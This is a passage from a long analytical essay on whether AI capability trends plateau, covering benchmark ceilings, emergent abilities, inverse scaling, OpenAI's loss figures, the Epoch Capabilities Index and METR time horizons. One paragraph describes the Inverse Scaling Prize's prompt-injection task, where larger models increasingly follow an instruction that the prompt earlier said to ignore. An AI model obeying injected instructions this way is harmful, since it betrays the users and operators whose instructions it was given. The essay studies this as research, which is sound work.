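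Finnveden's method did better. PaLM's average was almost exactly on the curve, with SuperGLUE (a suite of language tests that includes WiC) above it and the trivia, pronoun and text-completion tasks below it. ANLI's gains fitted an S-curve that had only just begun to rise in 2020. GPT-4's four scores were also on the curve on average, with ARC above it and WinoGrande and DROP below it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 64 times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 came close to the maximum on two of the four tasks, which roughly matches the forecast that a hundredfold increase in compute would not quite be enough for all of them.

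Finnveden listed reasons not to make too much of this success. The category weights and some of the assumed maximum scores were arbitrary. Google had also improved its methods since 2020, so a model exactly on the old curve had arguably underperformed. And tests that models have nearly solved are poor measures of further progress.

### Ceilings and unreliable tests

Mistakes in the answer key can cause a ceiling effect below 100%. Suppose the key to a two-choice test is wrong on 10% of the questions. A model that is always right scores 90%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, where the second term counts the questions on which it makes the same mistake as the key. Improving from 90% to 100% real accuracy therefore raises the score by only eight points, and the score then stays at 90%.

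Some answer keys are doubtful rather than wrong. The GPT-3 paper's sample question from WiC uses "outfitter" in two sentences, one about an outfitter supplying a safari and the other about a man going to an outfitter to buy boots. The official answer is that the meanings differ, presumably because one is a firm that equips expeditions and the other is a shop. Many careful readers would say they are the same. Even a model fine-tuned for WiC had reached only 76.1% by 2020, so the usable range above chance may be much narrower than it looks.

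Small tests give noisy scores. In CommitmentBank (CB), one of the "flat" tasks, a model judges whether a text implies a statement. The development set probably has 56 questions, since every accuracy score on it is a multiple of 1/56. With so few questions, chance alone moves a score of 66% by about six points in either direction. The four largest models scored 67.9%, 60.7%, 66.1% and 82.1%, and nobody could tell from these scores whether CB was levelling off. The last score, GPT-3's, was the highest of the eight models.

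### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and large models have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted it. They listed dozens of examples. On MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from law to mathematics, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. If abilities really arrive like this, flat scores on small models are almost no help in predicting how larger ones will do.

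In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. In the standard example, addition, a tester who marks 1,052 as wrong when the answer is 1,053 gives no credit for the three correct digits. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues counted correct digits instead, larger models did gradually better.

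The GPT-3 scores can illustrate the effect if we treat each three-digit sum as a task with four steps, one for each digit of the answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, janus's formula for long tasks gives *p*⁴ as the probability that it gets the whole answer right, so *p* is the fourth root of the reported score.

| Model | Whole answers right (reported) | Digits right (implied) |
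|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.15% | 20% |
| 350M | 0.45% | 26% |
| 760M | 0.30% | 23% |
| 1.3B | 0.55% | 27% |
| 2.7B | 0.75% | 29% |
| 6.7B | 0.90% | 31% |
| 13B | 8.4% | 54% |
| 175B | 80.4% | 95% |

The first six models look equally bad in the middle column, but the right-hand column shows slow improvement. Harder sums hide even more improvement. The reported arithmetic scores are multiples of 0.05%, which fits a test of 2,000 sums, and a model that gets all 2,000 six-digit answers wrong could still be getting up to a third of the digits right.

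A forecast based on digit accuracy would still have failed. The implied digit accuracy rises by about 6 points per tenfold increase in size over the first six models. Extending that line to GPT-3 gives a digit accuracy of 40% and a whole-answer score of 2.5%, but GPT-3 scored 80.4%. In this rough reconstruction, all-or-nothing scoring explains why the early scores looked flat but not why they rose steeply after 6.7 billion parameters. Digits differ in difficulty and their errors are correlated, so direct measurements like those of Schaeffer and colleagues are better evidence than digit accuracies estimated from fourth roots.

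Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. For six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer instead of the percentage correct. The loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance, but this did not let them predict the model size at which scores would start to rise sharply. They also pointed out that jumps occur on multiple-choice tests such as WiC and MMLU, where the model doesn't have to produce a string of digits.

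Multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since only the model's top choice counts. On a two-choice question, a model can raise its probability for the right option from 0.30 to 0.49 and still be marked wrong. More generally, according to slides from Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026), any score that changes smoothly with the probability of getting each token right will show no jump.

Both sides are partly right. Forecasters who record the probability a model gives to the right answer will often see progress that pass-or-fail scoring misses, so they should not assume that repeated scores of zero mean a stall. But people who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right, so for them the change is sudden even if accuracy on each digit improved gradually.

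### Hidden letters and weak prompts

An easy task can look impossible for a model because a token often contains several letters or digits. GPT-3 recovered 67.2% of words with stray punctuation between the letters, such as "r e!c.i p r o.c a/l", but only 0.44% of words spelled backwards, such as "taefed" for "defeat". The punctuation splits a word into single letters that the model can read in order, while a reversed word is split into a few unfamiliar chunks. Reversing a word is also harder in itself, so tokens may not explain the whole gap. Still, scores that never reach half a per cent on a task most schoolchildren can do are weak evidence of a general limit on reasoning.

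Prompts matter at least as much. With no example in the prompt, all eight models scored exactly 0% on WiC. Flipping a coin would have given 50%, so they must have failed to answer in the required form. One example brought them all to about 50%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the effect of size depended on the prompt. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters lowered the score from 66.2% to 60.5% without examples but raised it from 70.2% to 77.5% with them.

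Some methods that improve a model's answers may work only on large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering, beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Training on many written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but made much larger models better at them. A researcher who tried either method on a small model in 2020 would have concluded that it didn't help.

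For other tasks, the right method reduces the model size needed. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition. This helped even models with 40 million parameters, about 4,000 times fewer than GPT-3 had. The sudden improvement in GPT-3's addition was therefore found in models that had to answer immediately after seeing some examples, and is only weak evidence of how large a network must be to add.

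Sometimes testers aren't using the model they think they are. In the discussion of *Predictions for GPT-N*, one user reported that GPT-3 could produce only gibberish in Russian. Others wondered whether Russian letters took up too many tokens. Then someone placed a poem by Pushkin before the request and got a dozen lines of Russian verse that were roughly on topic, judging by a machine translation. Both testers were using GPT-3 through a computer game, which apparently gave people who wrote their own prompts a smaller model.

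### Tasks that got worse with size

On a few tasks, scores fell as models got larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks, the Inverse Scaling Prize, and reported the results in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They received 99 entries and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The models covered five orders of magnitude of training compute, and contestants could not see some of them, which made it harder to tailor a task to one company's models. Eleven entries won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a first or second prize.

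Mistaken answer keys would produce the same pattern, because a better model disagrees more often with a wrong key. McKenzie and colleagues therefore paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task. These people's answers matched the key at least 98% of the time, so the questions were easy for people.

| Suspected cause | Winning task | How a larger model goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
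| Memorised text outweighs the instruction | Memo Trap: write a famous quotation with a different ending | It gives the familiar ending |
| The training text contains the same mistake | Modus Tollens: from "if P then Q" and "not Q", conclude "not P" | It repeats a common error in logic |
| An easier task is hidden in the real one | NeQA: quiz questions with "not" added | It answers the question without the "not" |
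| The examples are correct but misleading | Hindsight Neglect: judge whether a bet was wise | It goes by the result of the bet |

The hindsight neglect task asks whether a bet was the right decision, given its odds and its outcome. Suppose Nadia can play a game with a 90% chance of losing $20 and a 10% chance of winning $50. On average she loses 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $50, or $13, so she shouldn't play. She plays anyway and wins. Asked whether she made the right decision, a model should answer no. But in all the examples in the prompt, the good bets happened to win and the bad ones happened to lose. A model can get every example right by checking whether the bet won, but this rule gives the wrong answer about Nadia. A larger model that has found this rule therefore scores lower than a small model that notices no pattern and guesses.

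Performance that worsens as models grow may recover in a still larger model. When researchers tested PaLM models of different sizes on the winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, scores on several tasks fell and then rose as the models got larger, a pattern they called U-shaped scaling. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed the same reversal on one of these tasks, hindsight neglect. OpenAI's earlier models had got worse with size, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly. Extrapolating the earlier decline would have given a wrong prediction, just as extrapolating flat scores had on other tasks.

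*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) adds that a reversal doesn't mean the task is solved. PaLM's largest version often did only about as well as the smallest, and even the best model was close to chance. Performance on four tasks kept falling as models grew under the standard test, although putting examples in the prompt or having the model write out its reasoning could change those trends. These methods help less in practice because most users don't include worked examples in their requests.

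Reversals also go the other way. On Prompt Injection, one of the winning tasks, models got better as they grew, up to a certain size, and then got worse. The task begins with an instruction to ignore any later instructions, and then includes one. Larger models may be more likely to follow any instruction in their input, which helps with most tasks but hurts with this one. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that even the direction of a trend found in small models may not hold for large ones.

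### What a true plateau would look like

A flat score is better evidence of a limit when we know why a larger model would fail too. For example, a model's depth limits how much it can compute for each token. If a task needs more sequential steps than the model has layers, and the model must answer immediately, adding parameters to the existing layers won't help. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task of this type. For each level of difficulty, a transformer with fewer than a minimum number of layers can't solve it.

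The retrieval task is also the clearest counterexample to the claim that all jumps come from scoring, because models below the minimum depth really do lack the ability. The depth limit is a less serious obstacle to a whole system, since developers can add layers, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, or let the model write out its steps. A lasting plateau is therefore plausible for long problems that a model must solve without writing out its steps, but much less plausible when it can write them out.

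Tasks in which an instruction conflicts with familiar text may also plateau, because pretraining strengthens the habit that causes the error. In Resisting Correction, the model must copy a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. Larger models tended to correct the mistakes, and McKenzie and colleagues show GPT-4 still doing so in one example. More pretraining could easily make this worse. Post-training can reward exact copying, so the plateau would last only until developers addressed the problem. If the necessary facts are missing from both the training text and the prompt, post-training doesn't help either, and a larger model can only guess better.

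The way ANLI was built can also create a different kind of plateau. If people write new questions to fool each new model, every model will score badly on its own set, and scores will stay flat even if the questions get harder every year. Low scores on such a test show that a model still has weaknesses, but testers would have to give new models the old questions to find out whether models are improving.

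Chance-level performance alone is weak evidence of a limit. In 2022, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still did no better than guessing on dozens of BIG-bench tasks, and Wei and colleagues considered these tasks the best candidates for the next sudden gains. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two measures, linearity and breakthroughness, that BIG-bench's creators had introduced to distinguish tasks with sudden gains from those that improve steadily. Both measure how scores have changed across existing models, so they have nothing to measure on a task where every model is still guessing.

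By late 2026, AI's main weakness was no longer on short tests with an answer key. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a growing gap between AI's performance on work that can be checked and its performance on open-ended work. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be checked, whereas deciding which research question is worth a year of effort is open-ended. The gap would grow if AI had stopped improving at open-ended work, but also if it were improving at both and improving faster at checkable work. To tell which is happening, judges who agree on what counts as good would have to measure AI's performance on the same open-ended work repeatedly.

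## Has the frontier stalled since? The record from 2023 to 2026

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that progress from pretraining had stalled. They said OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of larger models, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Few of the reports made clear whether loss had fallen more slowly than the scaling laws predicted, or had fallen as predicted without making the model much more useful.

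OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion with the model's developers, they treat each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase in scale. The half step therefore stands for about a tenfold increase. The developers still described loss as predictable. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for training models, reports that they preferred loss to benchmark scores as a measure of progress.

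The table gives OpenAI models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the general index that Epoch AI computes from many tests.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
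| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152 |

GPT-4.5 scored 11 points more than GPT-4, while GPT-4 scored only 7 more than GPT-3.5. The older scores are uncertain by several points in each direction, but they don't suggest that larger models had stopped improving. GPT-4.5 disappointed people because of the alternatives. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already scored 142, and two months after GPT-4.5, the much cheaper GPT-4.1 equalled its score. A bigger pretraining run still produced a better model in early 2025, but developers could get more for their money in other ways.

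### What OpenAI's loss data show

Outsiders could not check the reports of a scaling wall against loss figures until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's. The company measures loss on a fixed sample of its own private code, which its models can't have memorised from the web. GPT-4.5's developers had already relied on this kind of test. One of them said "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss", referring to a monorepo, a single repository for all of a company's code.

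overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts each loss to perplexity.

| Loss | What OpenAI links to it | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 2.69 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 2.48 |
| Below 0.80 | Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity | Below 2.23 |
| 0.76 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics | 2.14 |
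| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities (a forecast) | 1.97 to 2.01 |

These losses are much lower than GPT-3's 1.73 mainly because code is more predictable than prose, so the two can't go on one curve.

A Chinese account of the post, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), explains how OpenAI noticed the change at a loss of 0.76. The company had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and at about that loss, solutions began to appear one after another in its internal chat. Pachocki thinks deep learning research itself could see a similar "avalanche" as early as 2027. The forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is vaguer because it doesn't name a particular ability.

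METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain report that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since widened its estimate of the speedup to between four and ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted.

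At the slower rate, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years. At the faster rate, it takes less than a year, and the further drop to 0.69 would take a little over five months.

Even the slow rate overstates how much loss fell in the middle of the period. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to about 0.08 in three and a half years, which is no more than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. As Mowshowitz noted, loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. So OpenAI's mainline models went through a loss plateau, and the reports of late 2024 were right about that. But capability did not stall, since ECI rose by 26 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

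The clearest case is the pair Lorica pointed to, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses although o3 scored about 20 points higher. Writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't change the loss, because OpenAI measures loss on the base model's direct prediction of each token. But it can let a model solve a hard problem it would otherwise fail.

### Why did loss fall faster in 2026?

A change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may explain part of the flat stretch. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so the loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96 for a model that predicts the code equally well. A model that predicts it 5% better would still score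 0.91, and the chart would show no progress.

With that invented 5%, the true fall in loss before 2026 would be about 0.013 a year larger, and the later rate would be four to five times the earlier one instead of seven times. The switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain why loss fell so fast in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Another objection is that recent models train on more code, so a test made of code exaggerates their general improvement. Among the open-weight models Ivanov studied, those that predicted code well tended to predict other text well too. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI could have shifted its training towards code more than the developers of those models did.

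gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a base model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the methods that had piled up in the meantime, and then used chips it had not been able to put to good use before. The next big step came five or six months later, which leaves time for the three or four months that the largest training runs usually take. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

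If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should soon return to a slower decline. If its models are instead now speeding up its research, the decline should stay fast or get faster. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic's data favour the first explanation somewhat. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes the company's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies use different test data, so their losses cannot be compared directly. But if the limits of text or of the transformer design had caused OpenAI's plateau, Anthropic should have run into them too.

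### Capabilities that loss leaves out

If loss measured general ability, ECI should also have started rising faster in early 2026, but neither it nor a similar index from METR did. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many output tokens to work through a problem, and OpenAI's models have combined these two strengths in different proportions over the years. Both indexes let models reason at length, so they reflect both strengths, while loss reflects only the first.

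This would explain the whole record from GPT-4 onwards. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's models improved mostly at using long answers, and ECI rose while loss barely changed. In 2026 they improved quickly at prediction, and ECI could keep rising at its old pace if their use of long answers improved more slowly than before. METR published the idea as a note, which gets less review than its reports, and did not present it as established.

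Kaplan draws a similar distinction from Anthropic's experience. Loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities, as measured by ECI and in other ways, while hardly changing the loss.

Ivanov's estimate puts a number on this. It uses 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and a simple formula:

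ECI = constant + (a × loss of the base model) + (b × release date)

The second coefficient, *b*, measures how fast ECI rises among models whose base models predict text equally well. It was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast.

We can make a rough check with OpenAI's models. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, ECI rose 26 points in 2.75 years at nearly constant loss, or 9.5 points a year. This rate is slightly above the top of Ivanov's range, which isn't surprising for a period that includes the invention of reasoning models.

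Even if pretraining progress had stopped completely, AI would therefore have kept improving in recent years, but more slowly. It is less clear whether post-training alone could sustain progress for long. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and post-training as making that knowledge accessible. If that is right, post-training may eventually have little knowledge left to make accessible.

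### What the capabilities index measures

By spring 2026, ECI combined 37 benchmarks. A plain average of their scores would not work, because no model has taken every test and because old tests reach their ceilings. Epoch AI instead estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, choosing the values that best explain all the results. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a related index of mathematics tests uses this formula for the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

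p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit of extra ability raises this to 73%, two units to 88% and five to 99%. Easy questions therefore add almost nothing to the estimate of a strong model's ability, which has to come from harder ones. Models that took both old and new tests make it possible to put all the tests on one scale. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

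The distances on this scale depend on the formula, so a gain from 120 to 130 may not represent the same amount of progress as a gain from 150 to 160. A slight bend in the index could come from the choice of tests, but a stall would be easy to see because new models would stop beating old ones.

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes the irony that people were then saying pretraining had hit a wall. The best score rose from 154 in November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) to 162 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5), a rate of about 14 points a year, which is close to Epoch AI's long-run figure of 16.6 for the faster trend.

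Epoch AI tested whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and checking how well each predicted later results. On ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, an index based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like that. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that did show a speed-up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

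The index looks different when we follow one company at a time. In late 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each of the two leading companies had sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and dominated the frontier for a while, until Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and caught up. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both changes, with Anthropic adopting it later.

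A competing, more dramatic reading comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to 虎嗅网, METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought AI assistance was probably an important cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge the estimate.

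dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the published data and found that they also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, together with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. All these accounts agree that Anthropic's progress sped up. They disagree about whether the extra speed will last. If it came from reinforcement learning, it could fade once those training runs cost as much as pretraining and can no longer grow faster than the company's total supply of chips.

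### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

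The name can also mislead in another way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks about that long, GPT-5 always completed roughly a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals also knew little about each project beforehand, so their times are closer to a new contractor's than to an experienced employee's.

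*AI Doubling Rate* lists METR's figures for the oldest models, so a comparison can begin with GPT-2. METR uses a model called davinci-002 for GPT-3.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 8 months |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 11 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
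| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 14 hours | 2 to 3 months |

The last column is rough because METR enlarged its task set over time, but the pace from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was close to the average for the next few years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For models released from 2024 on, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates a smaller acceleration, with the trend becoming 40% faster in October 2024.

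The estimated doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, such as those from failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the trend wrong too.

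By May 2026 METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Todd, the longest task in the set takes about 30 hours. In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the second half of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

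A stronger objection, for people who want to know what models can do at work, is that the tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, unlike most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Part of the gap must come from the projections, which estimate horizons from ECI scores instead of measuring them. But with a gap this large, a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do two days of ordinary office work.

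### An exponential or an S-curve?

Every measurement so far could fit either an exponential, which keeps doubling, or the lower part of an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) argues for the S-curve. It reanalyses METR's data with separate curves for the contributions of base models and reasoning. The fit puts the turning point for base models, where growth is fastest and starts to slow, just after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It puts the turning point for reasoning in the near future, after which horizons would level off.

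The S-curve fitted far better than the other two kinds of growth tried in that model. It also had a smaller error than METR's exponential, but the paper says this comparison isn't rigorous because its own model has more adjustable parameters. A curve with more parameters can usually fit past data more closely, whether or not it predicts the future better.

METR rejects the S-curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve can't reveal how high the top will be. A little algebra shows why. If E is the horizon on an exponential and K is the ceiling, the matching S-curve is:

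horizon = E ÷ (1 + E ÷ K)

While E is far below K, the denominator is close to 1, and the S-curve almost coincides with the exponential. In the table's invented example, the exponential starts at one hour and doubles every six months, and the two S-curves have ceilings of 64 and 1,000 hours.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 64 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
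| 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 12.8 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 64 | 32 | 60 |
| 4 | 256 | 51 | 204 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 60 | 506 |

After two years the lower S-curve is only 20% below the exponential, too small a gap to detect when a single measurement can be off by a factor of two. At its turning point in year 3, it is still half as high as the exponential. A forecaster might not be confident of a slowdown until year 4, when most of the rise is over. The two S-curves are just as hard to tell apart in the first two years, although one ceiling is almost sixteen times as high as the other.

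METR is right that nobody can read a ceiling from the data, but for the same reason its good exponential fit is no evidence that the ceiling is far away. The test also has no task longer than 30 hours, so measured horizons would have to level off even if the models kept improving, and an S-curve fitted to them would reflect the limit of the test. Epoch AI's eight curves don't help here, because none of them levels off at a maximum.

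Evidence since February 2026 counts against an early plateau. By May, the best horizons were beyond the range that METR could measure, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in the November update. The separate turning point for base models looked plausible at first because OpenAI's loss was flat around September 2024, but the loss then fell faster than ever. An S-curve can't flatten and then steepen again, so a second one must have begun, as Gwern's account of progress would lead us to expect. Someone who fits an S-curve to past data assumes that no new method will arrive.

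### Which parts of the human range have models passed?

The best models predict text better than any human, and they score at the top of the human range in school mathematics contests. By December 2024, they had near-perfect scores on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American team in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In research mathematics, frontier models have surpassed leading experts on some of the hardest problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and everyone in speed and breadth. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most major areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that, by OpenAI's own count, its model fully solved 63% of these and proved special cases of another 27%. They add that 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, and that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. At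 least three of the results are good enough to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Only 21% are counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching, and the rest are general proofs. Each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 230 of the about 4,000 open problems it worked on, or around 6%. No mathematician has solved that many in a lifetime across so many fields.

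In software, models have reached the level of a skilled professional on self-contained tasks that a computer can check. They complete about half of the tasks that take a professional two working days, but they are still less reliable than a good professional. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a professional 14 hours, but reached 80% only on tasks that take about one hour.

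Models still perform below the range of human researchers on research work inside AI companies. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of tasks that should take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Models are weaker still at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These scores are low, but they don't show a plateau. OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months, and METR's judgement tasks are too new to show whether models are getting better at them.

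## What happened when people committed to predictions in advance

Since 2020, critics, developers and panels of forecasters have written down what they expected from AI before the results came in. Some expected too little progress and some too much. A few used such loose wording that nobody can say whether they were right.

### Questions that GPT-2 failed

Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient in January 2020, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. The essay showed simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. Given "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent", GPT-2 wrote "Creole". When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus concluded that GPT-2's approach had failed and that it was time to consider others. He did not say which questions a larger model would still get wrong, or for how long.

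In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave nine of these prompts, word for word, to an advanced version of GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he counts five to seven good answers, depending on how strictly they are judged. By then, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published new prompts that defeated the original GPT-3. The advanced version scored 4.5 out of 6 on a sample of those.

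Marcus's prompts had been public for two years, so OpenAI could have trained the new model on the answers. To check, Alexander also tried a similar prompt of his own each time, and he found no sign of this. A harder problem was that some prompts had no clear right answer. After "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", Marcus wanted "English", but both models wrote "Spanish". That is a reasonable continuation, because Americans seldom tell each other that they speak fluent English. When Alexander gave the model "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", it wrote "English".

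Marcus and Davis had also tested their prompts on a game that used a version of GPT-3 and dropped the ones it handled well. Keeping only the failures exaggerates the next model's improvement, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the old model might have passed some of the prompts on a second try. Alexander's results are therefore a poor measure of how much the models had improved, though they do show that most of these failures were not lasting limits.

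Alexander accepted that Marcus might still be right that the models lacked some kind of intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders, and said that even if it did, this would not show that such models were approaching general intelligence. On that view, scores on questions like these could not settle the larger dispute.

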